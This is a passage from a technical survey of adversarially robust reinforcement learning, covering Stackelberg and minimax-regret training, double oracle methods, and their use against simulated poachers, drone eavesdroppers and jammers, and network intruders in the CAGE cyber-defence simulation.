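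A zero-sum adversary may also learn to lower the reward without causing the failure that training is meant to prevent. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a self-driving car's reward includes comfort and efficiency, so an adversary can succeed by making the ride slow and jerky without causing a crash. They therefore reward their adversary only for collisions. Their complete method raised the success rate under attack by at least 27.9 percent over earlier methods, but it also constrains how the car learns, so the adversary's new goal may not explain all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues' maritime reward is similarly mixed, so a zero-sum eavesdropper could lower it by making the friendly drones waste their batteries, without intercepting anything.

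### Committing first

A *Stackelberg game* lets the adversary have goals of its own. The defender, called the leader, commits to a policy π. The adversary, called the follower, observes π and chooses the response BR(π) that is best for itself. The leader looks for the policy that maximizes

V(π, BR(π))

When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, this is the same as maximin. The results differ when, for example, an eavesdropper wants data but also wants to avoid capture.

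*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a leader and a follower each have two actions. The leader plays its first action with probability p. The follower earns p from its own first action and 1 − p from its second, so it chooses the second when p is below one half, and the leader earns 3 + p. When p is above one half, the follower chooses its first action and the leader earns 1 + p. The leader therefore earns 2 if it always plays its first action, 3 if it always plays its second, and 3.49 if it plays the first 49 percent of the time.

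At exactly one half the follower is indifferent. The usual convention is that it breaks the tie in the leader's favor, so the leader scores 3.5, but it could just as well leave the leader with 1.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) calls such commitments unstable. Moving to 49 percent removes the tie, but the follower's two actions are then worth 0.49 and 0.51 to it, so a slightly careless follower may pick the wrong one and leave the leader with 1.49.

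*Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers who make mistakes but choose better responses more often than worse ones. In its tests, a moderately error-prone attacker harmed the defender more than one who made no mistakes. Maximin is safer in this respect because no response in the allowed set, even a mistaken one, can lower the defender's expected score below the guaranteed minimum.

To train a leader, the algorithm has to account for how each change in the policy alters the response. If ψ stands for the leader's network weights and φ for the weights of the follower's best response, the leader's score changes at the rate

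dV/dψ = ∂V/∂ψ + (∂V/∂φ)(dφ/dψ)

In plain simultaneous learning, the leader uses only the first term and treats the follower as fixed. Some algorithms compute the second term, and others approximate it by predicting one learning step of the follower.

The resulting guarantee holds only if the attacker can observe the policy and has the goals the designer assumed. Policy regret is based on a similar idea. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies it to adversaries that respond only to the defender's last few policies, so their behavior stabilizes once the defender's policy stops changing.

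### Worst-case regret

*Minimax regret* training minimizes the largest regret in the allowed set:

max [V*(σ) − V(π, σ)]

where V*(σ) is the best score that any policy can earn against σ. The bracket is the cross-test loss from the previous section, with σ as the new adversary, so this criterion directly limits the harm an unexpected path can do. If the largest regret is r, the policy comes within r of the best attainable score against every adversary in the set. An adversary that nobody can beat doesn't distort the choice, because V* is low for it too.

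Regret training is usually set up as a game in which a teacher looks for situations where the learner's regret is high, and the learner trains on them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that if the game reaches equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the learner can solve every solvable situation.

Regret training helped the mouse. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner caused high regret, so the teacher selected them far more often than random sampling would have. All the regret-based methods worked when those mazes made up 1 percent of the underlying supply, while randomized training needed 10 percent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy within a small margin of the minimax-regret optimum stays within that margin of the best score under any mixture of mazes. Their proof assumes that the mouse sees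 the whole maze. A defender that can't tell which adversary it faces has some regret that no policy can avoid, so the margin must be wider to account for it.

The main difficulty is that V* is unknown. PAIRED trains a second policy and estimates regret by comparing the two policies' scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this can fail early in training, when both policies do badly in a hard but solvable case. The estimated regret is then zero, so the case appears useless for training. FARR instead trains a new policy for every case it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation.

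Estimating regret takes less computation if the highest score seen so far in each situation stands in for the best possible score. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a more complex maze with keys and chests, high scores rarely came up by chance, the estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than randomized training. The same method did well when the researchers supplied the exact best scores. Luck can also make the estimate too high. If an eavesdropper moves at random, for example, one lucky episode sets a high score that no policy can match on average. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that the teacher may concentrate on tasks where the learner does poorly only because of randomness.

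A policy that training misses can change the decision in the table. Suppose a fourth policy, D, would score 0, 0 and 12, but training never finds it. If the designer knew about D, the largest regrets of A, B and C would be 10, 7 and 8, and B would replace C as the best choice.

Regret training can also stop improving too early. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the learner has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the teacher keeps choosing situations where regret can't be reduced further. For example, an eavesdropper that no sensor can detect might cause a regret of 2 whatever the defender does. The teacher would then never choose a visible eavesdropper that causes a regret of 1.9, even though better flying could remove that regret. The paper's refinement continues training on the cases that can still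 improve.

Even with accurate estimates, the learner and teacher may never reach equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider equilibrium unlikely when both are neural networks. They give the teacher a fixed list of situations, let it adjust only their probabilities, and reward it for spreading the probability out. They prove that this version converges, though only to a policy that small adjustments can't improve. In their experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because the algorithm performed better without them.

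### Keeping every policy: double oracle

Alternating training can cycle because each side responds only to the other's latest policy. The *double oracle* method keeps the earlier ones. An oracle, in this context, is any procedure that finds a best response. The method has five steps:

1. Give each side a short list of policies.
2. Record the score of every policy on one list against every policy on the other.
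3. Find an equilibrium of this small game, meaning a probability for each policy such that neither side can gain by changing its own probabilities.
4. For each side, find the best response to the other side's mixture among all possible policies, not just those on the list.
5. If either response improves on the equilibrium score, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the one-step left-or-right game, suppose both lists start with "left". The eavesdropper's best response is "right", so it adds "right" to its list. The eavesdropper now goes right in the small game, so the jammer adds "right" too. Once both lists contain both moves, each player chooses left or right with equal probability at equilibrium. No response beats this, so the method stops.

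At that point, the defender's mixture is a maximin policy for the full game. If the designer stops sooner, the two best responses still bound how far the mixture is from maximin. The adversary's best response gives the worst-case return of the defender's current mixture, and the defender's best response gives an upper limit on the worst-case return that any policy could guarantee.

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes games in which each side needs only two policies at equilibrium, but the double oracle algorithm can take at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds to finish if it makes unlucky choices among equally good responses. Here k grows in proportion to the number of states. At k = 21, the algorithm can take more than a million rounds.

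*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted double oracle to deep learning as *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. Each strategy on a side's list is a neural network, and simulated matches supply the scores. In each round, reinforcement learning trains a new network against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. Those opponents don't change during the round, so the task is an ordinary decision process. The trained response is only approximate, so when a round brings no improvement, either no better response exists or training failed to find one.

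The designer chooses how to weight the stored opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest one brings back the cycling. Using equilibrium weights gives the double oracle algorithm, but the new network then never trains against opponents with zero weight. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored opponent a minimum probability.

They tested a faster, parallel variant of PSRO in laser tag, where two agents with a limited view earn points by hitting each other with a beam. They also trained pairs of agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, using a different random seed for each run, and then swapped opponents between runs. The swap cut the pair's combined score by 34 percent on a small map where the agents could see almost everything, and by 72 percent on a map where they saw much less. With the PSRO variant, the drops were 5.5 and 15 percent.

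This is strong evidence that agents can overfit to a training opponent, since the opponents differed only in their random seed. But the combined score doesn't show how much each agent lost. In two other games, which needed little coordination, swapping made almost no difference.

### Patrols against uncertain poachers

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, used double oracle to minimize regret for rangers in a wildlife park. Each month the rangers divide a limited patrol effort among squares one kilometer wide. The probability that poachers attack a square is

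logistic(z + βa + ηb)

where a is last month's patrol effort in the square, b is last month's effort in the neighboring squares, and z is the square's attractiveness to poachers. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rangers' reward is the amount of wildlife left at the end of the planning period.

The researchers fitted models of this kind to seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In every fit β was negative and η was positive, so patrols reduced poaching where they took place but pushed some of it into neighboring squares. The simulated poachers are scripted adversaries that react to the defender. The rangers know the script's form but only a range for each z.

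In the regret game, the rangers' opponent is "nature", which sets the z values within their ranges to make the rangers' regret as large as possible. The algorithm, MIRROR, has a separate oracle for each side. The rangers' oracle trains a policy against the current mixture of z values. It can minimize regret by maximizing reward, because the best attainable score for each setting doesn't depend on what the rangers do.

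Nature's oracle has a harder task because it must find damaging z values and a good policy for those values at the same time. It sometimes adjusts the values, sometimes the policy and sometimes both, to widen the gap between that policy's score and the rangers'. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one setting sometimes scored lower there than a policy trained for another, so they also train policies for slightly altered settings and add them all to the rangers' list.

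MIRROR provably gets within any chosen tolerance of the smallest possible worst-case regret in a finite number of rounds. The proof assumes exact best responses, which the trained networks don't provide, and in practice the researchers stop after ten rounds.

In simulations with 25 to 100 squares, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting tested. One rival method planned as if each z lay in the middle of its range, which is like training a patrol against a single assumed adversary. With longer planning periods, the rival methods' regret rose sharply, while MIRROR's rose only slightly. The comparison favors MIRROR somewhat, because some rivals were not designed to minimize regret. The researchers also measured regret in each setting against the best policy they had found, so the true regrets may be higher.

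### Choosing the allowed set

No criterion protects the defender from an adversary outside the allowed set, but a larger set isn't always better. If the opening table included a fourth adversary so strong that A scored 1 against it and B and C scored 0, the worst-case criterion would favor A, which it previously ranked last. The regret criterion would still favor C, because none of the three falls more than 1 point short of the best score against the new adversary.

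Regret has the opposite weakness. If the fourth adversary is so weak that A scores 20, C scores 10 and B scores 5, the regret criterion switches to A, while the worst-case criterion stays with B. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticizes earlier worst-case methods for assuming that someone has already tuned the set to exclude unrealistically hard cases.

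One way to limit the set is to start from data. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) trains a generative model on poaching records from another Ugandan park, Murchison Falls, and allows any poacher behavior within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model. A double oracle method then finds the mixture of patrols with the best worst-case result. Compared with treating the learned model as exact, this cut average regret by 62 to 74 percent and worst-case regret by 59 to 79 percent, on real and synthetic data. The benefit shrank when the researchers set the divergence limit too high. The method plans one round of patrols at a time, so the results don't show whether the gains last over a sequence of decisions. The divergence limit also excludes any behavior to which the model assigns zero probability.

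The way a training program generates adversaries can unintentionally narrow the set. Some of the regret methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested could only replay mazes that the generator had produced. If the generator never put the cheese away from the corner, those methods couldn't discover the problem. A method that edited mazes could find it if its edits could move the cheese.

Training on a set of predefined paths leaves a similar gap, however many paths the set contains. The eavesdroppers on these paths do not react to the jammer, so the jammer never trains against one that does, whichever criterion the designer chooses.

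## Simulated wireless networks: moving eavesdroppers and jammers

Most studies of secure drone communication assume that the eavesdropper stays in one place or moves predictably, according to *Digital Twin Enabled Simultaneous Learning and Modeling for UAV-assisted Secure Communications*. The paper gives no count, but the examples in a survey by Cai and colleagues are consistent with its claim. The survey lists seven defenses against eavesdropping that use convex optimization, which calculates a flight plan directly instead of training a policy. Four assume a stationary eavesdropper and three a flying one. Its reinforcement learning examples include one design that needs to know the eavesdroppers' locations in advance and another in which the eavesdroppers move around on the ground. The survey selects examples rather than sampling the field, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

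*Resilient Path Planning for UAVs in Data Collection under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and Gursoy, 2023) reviews earlier work on jamming, much of which puts the jammer on the ground. In one of the studies it covers, drones learned to aim their antennas while a hostile drone on a fixed path jammed them. In another, the jammer could change its path and power but had no policy for adapting them to the drone.

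Cai and colleagues describe a design that first trains drones against a varied population of simulated jammers, including fixed, random, sweeping and learning ones, and then fine-tunes the policy for the place where it will operate. Against fixed and sweeping jammers, the policy earned 20 to 30 percent more reward than two methods without this preparation. Both kinds of jammer were in the training population, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle an unfamiliar one. The drones also defend themselves by choosing channels and transmit power, not by moving. Yang and colleagues still list resistance to unknown interference as an open problem and warn that intelligent jammers can learn a drone's flight patterns.

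Huang and colleagues claim that predefined paths make trained models perform worse, but the two studies they describe just before don't fit this claim well. One protects a maritime relay from a moving eavesdropper, but Cai and colleagues list what appears to be the same design under convex optimization, so it has no trained policy that could get worse. The other uses reinforcement learning, but against a jammer rather than an eavesdropper. A precomputed flight plan can also fail if the eavesdropper doesn't follow the assumed path, but that is a different problem from a policy that has learned the wrong behavior.

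### Predicting where the eavesdropper is

Huang and colleagues' own design is meant to work without a known path. The controller always has the positions and transmit powers of its own two drones, and it calculates the ship's position from a model of how the ship moves. The hostile drone's position is sometimes missing. To fill the gaps, the controller stores the most recent positions and passes them to a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a common type of recurrent network.

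An LSTM carries a memory C from one slot to the next and updates it by

Cₙ = fₙ · Cₙ₋₁ + iₙ · C̃ₙ

where C̃ₙ is new content computed from the latest positions. The *forget gate* fₙ and the *input gate* iₙ lie between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to add. An *output gate* oₙ then sets how much of the memory to use in the current slot:

hₙ = oₙ · tanh(Cₙ)

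Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A final layer converts hₙ into an estimated position. Training adjusts the gates, so the network can learn to retain a steady heading for many slots and ignore a brief swerve.

After the prediction, the controller discards the stored path and gives the policy a single position for the hostile drone, which is the observed one if available and the predicted one otherwise. This shrinks the policy's input and reduces the computation needed for training. But a single position doesn't show which way the drone is heading, so the policy has to respond identically to an approaching eavesdropper and a departing one at the same position. This does little harm if the eavesdropper always approaches during training, because the policy can learn responses that suit that direction, but it could do a lot of harm if the real eavesdropper turned around.

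The second part of the design deals with situations with several good actions. Suppose the jammer could move to the left or the right of the eavesdropper. From either side it would jam only the eavesdropper, but from the middle it would jam the ship too. Soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that the design builds on, usually represents the policy as one broad peak over the possible actions. If that peak has to cover both good moves, its center may fall on the bad one between them.

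Huang and colleagues address this with a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress actions and reconstruct them. The encoder turns an action into a short code, and the decoder turns the code back into the action. Both networks also receive the state and a measure of the action's quality, called the *advantage*:

tanh(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the expected score after the controller takes action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected score from that state overall. An action's advantage is positive when Q(s, a) exceeds V(s), meaning the action is better than usual. After the autoencoder learns how good and bad actions differ, the policy chooses a code, and the decoder converts it into an action with the advantage set to its maximum of 1. Different codes can represent different good moves, so the policy can choose left or right instead of blending the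 two.

The researchers tested an eavesdropper that approaches the ship to hear better and one that moves away to escape detection. They compared their algorithm with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms and a greedy rule that maximizes the immediate reward. Their algorithm achieved the highest total secrecy rate in both cases. It also used the least energy against the retreating eavesdropper. Against the approaching one, it used close to the least, and the algorithm that used the least provided no useful secrecy. Without jamming, the total secrecy rate was around zero.

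Huang and colleagues show a separate learning curve for each pattern, so each policy apparently trained on the pattern it was tested on. They take the good results on both patterns as a sign of robustness, but the results suggest that the algorithm can learn to handle either eavesdropper, not that one trained policy can handle both.

The researchers could have run a cross-test with little extra work by swapping the two trained policies and comparing the results with the scores they already had.

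Even that would have left out eavesdroppers that adapt, since in both patterns the eavesdropper moves relative to the ship and does not react to the jammer. The simulation also stops the eavesdropper from coming too close to the relay, where a purposeful eavesdropper would want to be.

It is also unclear how much path prediction contributes. The paper reports neither the LSTM's accuracy nor the results of a version without it, so the improvement over standard algorithms could come entirely from the autoencoder. Huang and colleagues suggest updating the LSTM periodically with fresh data as the eavesdropper's habits change, but they don't simulate such a change.

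### An eavesdropper that reacts

The eavesdropper in *Digital Twin Enabled Simultaneous Learning and Modeling for UAV-assisted Secure Communications* learns where to fly. Three friendly drones collect data from 30 ground users in an area two kilometers square and send it to a base station, either directly or through one another. A hostile drone tries to intercept the transmissions, and all the drones have a top speed of 20 meters per second. In each slot, a friendly drone can either handle data or jam. The friendly drones know the jamming signal in advance, so the model assumes they can remove it from what they receive. Jamming therefore uses up transmission time but doesn't disrupt their reception, unlike in the maritime case, where it can drown out the signal to the ship.

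The friendly side tries to maximize its *secure throughput*,

U = u − λE

where u is the amount of data that reaches the base station, E is the amount the eavesdropper intercepts, and λ sets how heavily leaks count. The researchers treat the contest as a Stackelberg game in which the friendly drones commit to a strategy and the eavesdropper responds. They train the two sides in turn, each against the other's current policy, until the rewards settle.

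The flight paths show interactions that a predefined path rules out. In one run, the eavesdropper approaches the third friendly drone, which starts jamming. The eavesdropper then heads for the first drone, which also starts jamming, and the eavesdropper retreats to the middle of the area. In another run, the third drone has to jam all the time. It follows the eavesdropper and drives it into a corner, away from the other two drones.

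Switching roles worked better than having one drone jam permanently. It reduced the eavesdropper's throughput to about 2, from about 3 with no jamming. Permanent jamming earned roughly the same overall reward as no jamming, perhaps because it left only two drones to carry data.

Trial and error in a real network would expose data to the eavesdropper, so the researchers do most of the training in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network that they correct with observations from the field. In their experiments, the field is also simulated. The twin predicts radio conditions and the eavesdropper's next position by *Gaussian process regression*, which bases each prediction on past observations and relies most on those from similar situations. It also calculates each prediction's uncertainty. The friendly drones receive a bonus for going where the uncertainty is high, and their observations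 there improve the twin.

The published formula for the eavesdropper's next position uses its current position but has no term for the friendly drones' actions. Between corrections, the eavesdropper in the twin therefore seems to follow its usual movement pattern without reacting to the drones. The twin can reflect a change in the real eavesdropper's strategy only after new observations.

The abstract reports that the method converges about 12 percent faster than the benchmarks and increases secure throughput by 8.6 percent. Training in the twin levels off after about 4,000 interactions with the real network, compared with about 5,000 (25 percent more) for training directly in that network. The full method and direct training reach about the same throughput, so the 8.6 percent gain is presumably over weaker methods, such as a twin without the uncertainty bonus.

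None of these figures measures the harm done by assuming the wrong path. The researchers write that assuming static or predictable eavesdroppers makes security measures ineffective in practice, but they don't train a policy against such an eavesdropper and then test it against the adaptive one.

Their training curves approximate a cross-test. Whenever the eavesdropper retrains, the friendly policy stays the same and its reward dips. The friendly drones then retrain and recover some of the reward, and the amount they recover estimates the cross-test loss. The dips were smaller for policies trained with the uncertainty bonus than for those trained without it in the same kind of twin. But every policy had already trained against a learning eavesdropper, so the dips don't measure how a policy trained against a fixed path would have performed.

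### Stationary jammers in unexpected places

Wang and Gursoy test policies against adversaries that weren't used in training. A drone has to collect data from five to ten ground sensors and reach its destination before a deadline, without hitting obstacles or two other drones flying nearby. A jammer interferes with the drone's reception. The drone can download from a sensor only if the sensor's signal is at least 3.5 times as strong as the jamming and background noise combined, so jamming shrinks the area where the drone can download from each sensor.

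A flight counts as a *success* if the drone arrives on time without a collision, even if it has missed some of the data. The researchers separately report the share of the data that the drone collected on successful flights.

The first tests used a jammer that sits on the ground and transmits constantly. A policy trained without a jammer succeeded on 99.4 percent of flights when none was present. With a jammer at one of five locations, success fell to between 84.8 and 97.2 percent, averaged over 5,000 flights per location. The drone flew in loops and arrived late, although it still collected at least 96 percent of the data on successful flights.

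The researchers then trained a new policy with a jammer at the center of the area and tested it with the jammer at each of the five locations. The policy succeeded on 98.8 percent of flights with the jammer at the center and 98.6 to 99.1 percent with it elsewhere, so training on the wrong location did almost no harm to the success rate here.

The policy had no information about the jammer's position, so it couldn't learn to steer around it. It seems to have learned instead to fly closer to each sensor before trying to download. A second defense supports this explanation. The researchers trained another policy without a jammer, but required the sensor's signal to be 3.9 times as strong as the noise instead of 3.5. That policy succeeded on 97.7 to 98.8 percent of flights against the same jammers, almost as often as the policy trained with a jammer.

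The rewards, which also reflect flight time, varied more. The policy trained on the central jammer earned 68.7 with the jammer at the center and 58.6 with it in one of the unfamiliar locations. Some of that difference may be a cross-test loss, or the location may be harder. Testing a policy trained with the jammer in that location would have shown which.

Jammers that switched on and off did less damage, because the drone could wait for a pause in the jamming. The undefended policy succeeded on 96.9 percent of flights against a jammer that transmitted for 50 seconds of every minute, and on 99.1 percent against a stronger one that transmitted for 40 seconds.

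### Jammers that learn to chase

The flying jammers were far more destructive. Wang and Gursoy took two policies trained without a jammer, one with a 100-second deadline and the other with a 200-second deadline. They froze both and used reinforcement learning to train four jammers against them. Jammers 1 and 3 trained against the 100-second policy, and jammers 2 and 4 against the 200-second policy. Jammers 1 and 2 transmitted at about 0.33 milliwatts, and jammers 3 and 4 at 0.1 milliwatts.

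Each jammer could track the drone, had the locations of the active sensors and could read the drone's reports on its own signal quality. The researchers made the jammers this strong to study a bad case. Against jammer 1, the success rate of the 100-second policy fell from 98.9 to 0.7 percent.

Jammer movement made a large difference. The 200-second policy is probably the same one used in the stationary tests, since the two had identical records before the flying jammers were introduced. A stationary jammer left the policy with a success rate of at least 84.8 percent, while jammer 2, flying with equal power, reduced it to 7.6 percent. Part of the difference comes from altitude, since the flying jammers operated at 30 meters, much closer to the drone's altitude of 50 meters than the stationary jammers were.

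The researchers then trained a new policy against each jammer and tested two of these policies against all four jammers. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Jammer | Power (milliwatts) | Original policy | Policy trained on this jammer | Policy trained on jammer 2 | Policy trained on jammer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 81.9 |
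| 3 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 87.2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 33.7 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 98.4 |

The policy trained on jammer 4 does 15.4 points worse against jammer 1 than against jammer 4. About 3.7 points of that drop occur because jammer 1 is a harder opponent, since even the policy trained on it reaches only 94.7 percent. The remaining 11.7 points or so come from the mismatch between training and test. For jammer 2, the same calculation attributes about 12.9 points to the mismatch.

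Jammer 3 provides the cleanest comparison because it has the same power as jammer 4 and is barely harder to beat. The policy trained on jammer 4 still drops to 87.2 percent against jammer 3, and the mismatch accounts for 10.9 of the 11.2 points lost. Each jammer learned to attack a different policy, so they probably chase the drone differently. This is good evidence that a change in an adversary's behavior can hurt a trained policy even if the adversary's equipment stays the same.

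By contrast, the policy trained on jammer 2 matches or beats the success rate of the specially trained policy against jammers 1 and 3, and falls only 1.5 points short against jammer 4. Training against a powerful jammer may have taught it caution that also works against weaker ones. But power can't be the whole explanation, since the policy trained on jammer 4 struggled against a jammer no stronger than its own. Only two policies were tested against unfamiliar jammers, so we can't tell which features of a training opponent produce a policy that transfers well.

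Multiplying the success rate by the share of data collected on successful flights gives a rough estimate of how much of the available data those flights delivered. Against jammer 2, the policy trained on jammer 4 delivers about 65 percent of the data and the specially trained policy about 68 percent, so a gap of 12.9 points in success rate shrinks to about 2 points in data. Against jammers 1 and 3, the gap remains close to 10 points. The policy trained on jammer 2 also looks less universal when measured by data. Against jammer 1, it delivers about 78 percent, compared with 83 percent for the specially trained policy, even though their success rates are almost identical.

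### What else changed in the retraining

Retraining raised the success rate against jammer 1 from 0.7 to 94.7 percent, but Wang and Gursoy also gave the new policies looser deadlines, and success depends on arriving in time. They also added the jammer's recent positions to the policies' inputs and a penalty for flying too close to it. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from training against the right opponent.

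Comparisons among the retrained policies are fairer because all of them had the new inputs and the new penalty. But if some had longer deadlines than others, the extra time could account for part of the gaps in the table.

The jammers' policies also stayed fixed while the drone retrained. Each jammer had learned to chase a drone following its original policy, and the flight paths show a jammer failing to keep up with the retrained drone. Wang and Gursoy give this as one reason for the recovery. A jammer that could also retrain might catch up again, as the eavesdropper in the digital-twin experiments did each time its turn to train came. The 94.7 percent success rate was therefore achieved against a jammer that had stopped learning, and it may be well above what the drone could sustain against one that kept learning.

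The experiments did not test the policy trained on a stationary jammer against a flying one, which would have directly tested a common assumption. The policy still worked when the jammer was in a different place than in training, but flying closer to the sensors, as it tends to do, might not help if the jammer follows.

### When a rough estimate is enough

The retrained policies in the table always knew where the jammer was. Wang and Gursoy also tried a more realistic version in which the drone can sense the jammer only within a certain distance. When the jammer is out of range, the drone assumes that it will continue at its average velocity over the last few slots:

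estimated next position = last position + average velocity × length of a slot

With this estimate, the drone earned almost as much reward during training as it did with full knowledge of the jammer's position. The researchers give two reasons. The jammer can't change speed or direction abruptly, so its recent movement is a good predictor of its next position. And a jammer too far away to sense is also too far away to cause much interference, so errors in the estimate have little effect.

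This suggests that uncertainty about an adversary's position can be fairly harmless. The only evidence is rewards during training, and the researchers don't report success rates for the version with estimated positions. The policy also trained with the same kind of jammer throughout, so the result shows the effect of limiting what the drone can see, not of changing how the jammer behaves.

Eavesdroppers may be harder to track than jammers, because a jammer has to transmit while an eavesdropper can listen in silence. Huang and colleagues also assume that their eavesdropper can hide its position without flying away. A drone that disappears from view close to the relay can do a lot of damage before anyone sees it again. Their LSTM might be worth its complexity in that situation, particularly if the eavesdropper turns in ways that an average velocity would miss. They didn't compare the LSTM with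 an estimate based on average velocity, so the simpler method might have done just as well.

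## Simulated computer networks: intruders that change route

An intruder in a computer network moves by taking over one machine and using it to reach the next. Cross-tests are more common in this field than in drone communications, partly because researchers share a simulator that includes several ready-made intruders.

### The CAGE simulation

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition to build an automatic network defender. The simulated network has 13 machines in three sections. The user section contains ordinary computers, the enterprise section contains three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational section contains three more computers and a critical server that keeps a factory running. The intruder starts with full control of one user machine, and the defender can't remove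 it from that machine.

To advance, the intruder must find the machines in a section, scan one for open services, break in through a weakness and then raise its access to full control. Once it fully controls the critical server, it can disrupt the factory at every step.

The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. It can look for signs of intrusion across the whole network or examine one machine closely. It can also set up a decoy, a fake service that takes one step to install and usually costs the intruder at least two steps. "Remove" ejects an intruder that has broken into a machine but doesn't yet have full control. "Restore" resets the machine and works even against full control, but it carries a penalty because it interrupts normal use. The reward at each step is

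−0.1(h − 1) − s − c − 10d

where h is the number of ordinary computers under the intruder's full control and s is the number of servers. The value of c is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and d is 1 if the intruder disrupts the critical server.

B-line and Meander, the scripted intruders introduced earlier, come from this competition. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes B-line as having a map of the network in advance and taking nearly the same quick route to the critical server each time. It therefore resembles an adversary on a predefined path, although its timing depends on which attacks succeed. Meander has no map and tries to take full control of every machine in a section before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender overreacts to false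 alarms.

*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiniCAGE, a faster version of the same simulation. MiniCAGE merges the different decoys into one action per machine, which leaves 53 actions. Six pairings of scripted defenders and intruders produced matching scores in the two versions. Emerson and colleagues also found errors in the original. For example, some break-ins often didn't appear in the defender's observations, and others didn't reliably trigger a penalty. These errors probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned there.

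### How often researchers assume a fixed attacker

McFadden and colleagues, who ran the MiniCAGE cross-test described earlier, narrowed 1,603 papers to 66, published between 2018 and 2025, that were well cited or appeared in leading venues. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 problems and gave it the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases. Every paper had at least two problems, and the average was 5.8.

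The earlier counts of papers that neglected change over time don't separate those that assumed a fixed attacker from those that ignored other changes, such as software updates. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defense, so the review can't establish how common the fixed-attacker assumption is in that field.

It also found that researchers reported no repeated training runs in 38 of the papers. This affects how far we can trust cross-tests, because the result for a policy from a single training run may mostly reflect luck.

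### Training on one intruder and testing on another

In their full cross-test, McFadden and colleagues also train and test defenders against a mixture of B-line and Meander. The last column below gives each defender's largest loss compared with a defender trained specifically against the intruder it faced.

| Trained on | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on mixture | Largest loss against one intruder |
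|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 | 43.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 | 60.0 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 | 21.2 |

The mismatch lowers scores even more when a defender trained on Meander faces B-line. It scores 60 points below the B-line specialist, and it does worse against B-line than against Meander. This may be because Meander takes a long time to reach the critical server, so the defender has had little practice at protecting that server early.

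Training on the mixture cuts the largest loss to about half that of the B-line specialist. By measures other than regret, the mixture offers little or no advantage. Its average score against mixed intruders is 1.2 points better than the B-line specialist's, well within the margin of error, and its lowest score is about the same as the Meander specialist's.

Training on the mixture also has a drawback, because the resulting defender does worse against each intruder than the specialist for that intruder. Kiely and colleagues describe the same trade-off among competition entries. King and colleagues found an exception, in which a defender trained only on Meander scored slightly lower against Meander than one trained on both Meander and B-line. Practice against B-line may have taught the second defender something useful that rarely came up in practice against Meander.

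All the MiniCAGE defenders probably played well below the best possible level. The competition's winning entry lost about 17 points to Meander in 100 steps, while the MiniCAGE specialist lost 61. The sizes of the losses in the table may therefore depend on the training method.

Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, got much better results on the same kind of test with a defender that represents the network as a graph of connected machines. It scored −15.93 against B-line after training only on Meander, and −20.76 against Meander after training only on B-line. The competition winner, which had prepared for both intruders, scored about −14 and −17 in 100-step games. The graph-based defender therefore seems to lose little by training on the wrong intruder, although its scores against Meander varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.52.

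### Changing only the order of moves

The table gives the full results of the test, mentioned earlier, in which McFadden and colleagues changed only who acts first in each step.

| Trained with | Intruder first | Defender first | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Mixed order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The 55.5-point drop reported earlier occurs when a defender trained to act first has to act second. The opposite change causes a drop of only 5.2 points. The larger drop is comparable to the one caused by training against the wrong intruder.

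The rules of the simulation suggest an explanation for the asymmetry, although the researchers didn't test it. Suppose the defender notices a break-in at the end of a step. If the defender acts first in the next step, it can use the "remove" action, which carries no penalty, but if the intruder acts first, it gains full control and "remove" fails. A defender trained to act first could therefore come to rely on an action that fails when it acts second. One trained to act second would have to learn safer responses, such as decoys or restoring the machine, which still work when it acts first.

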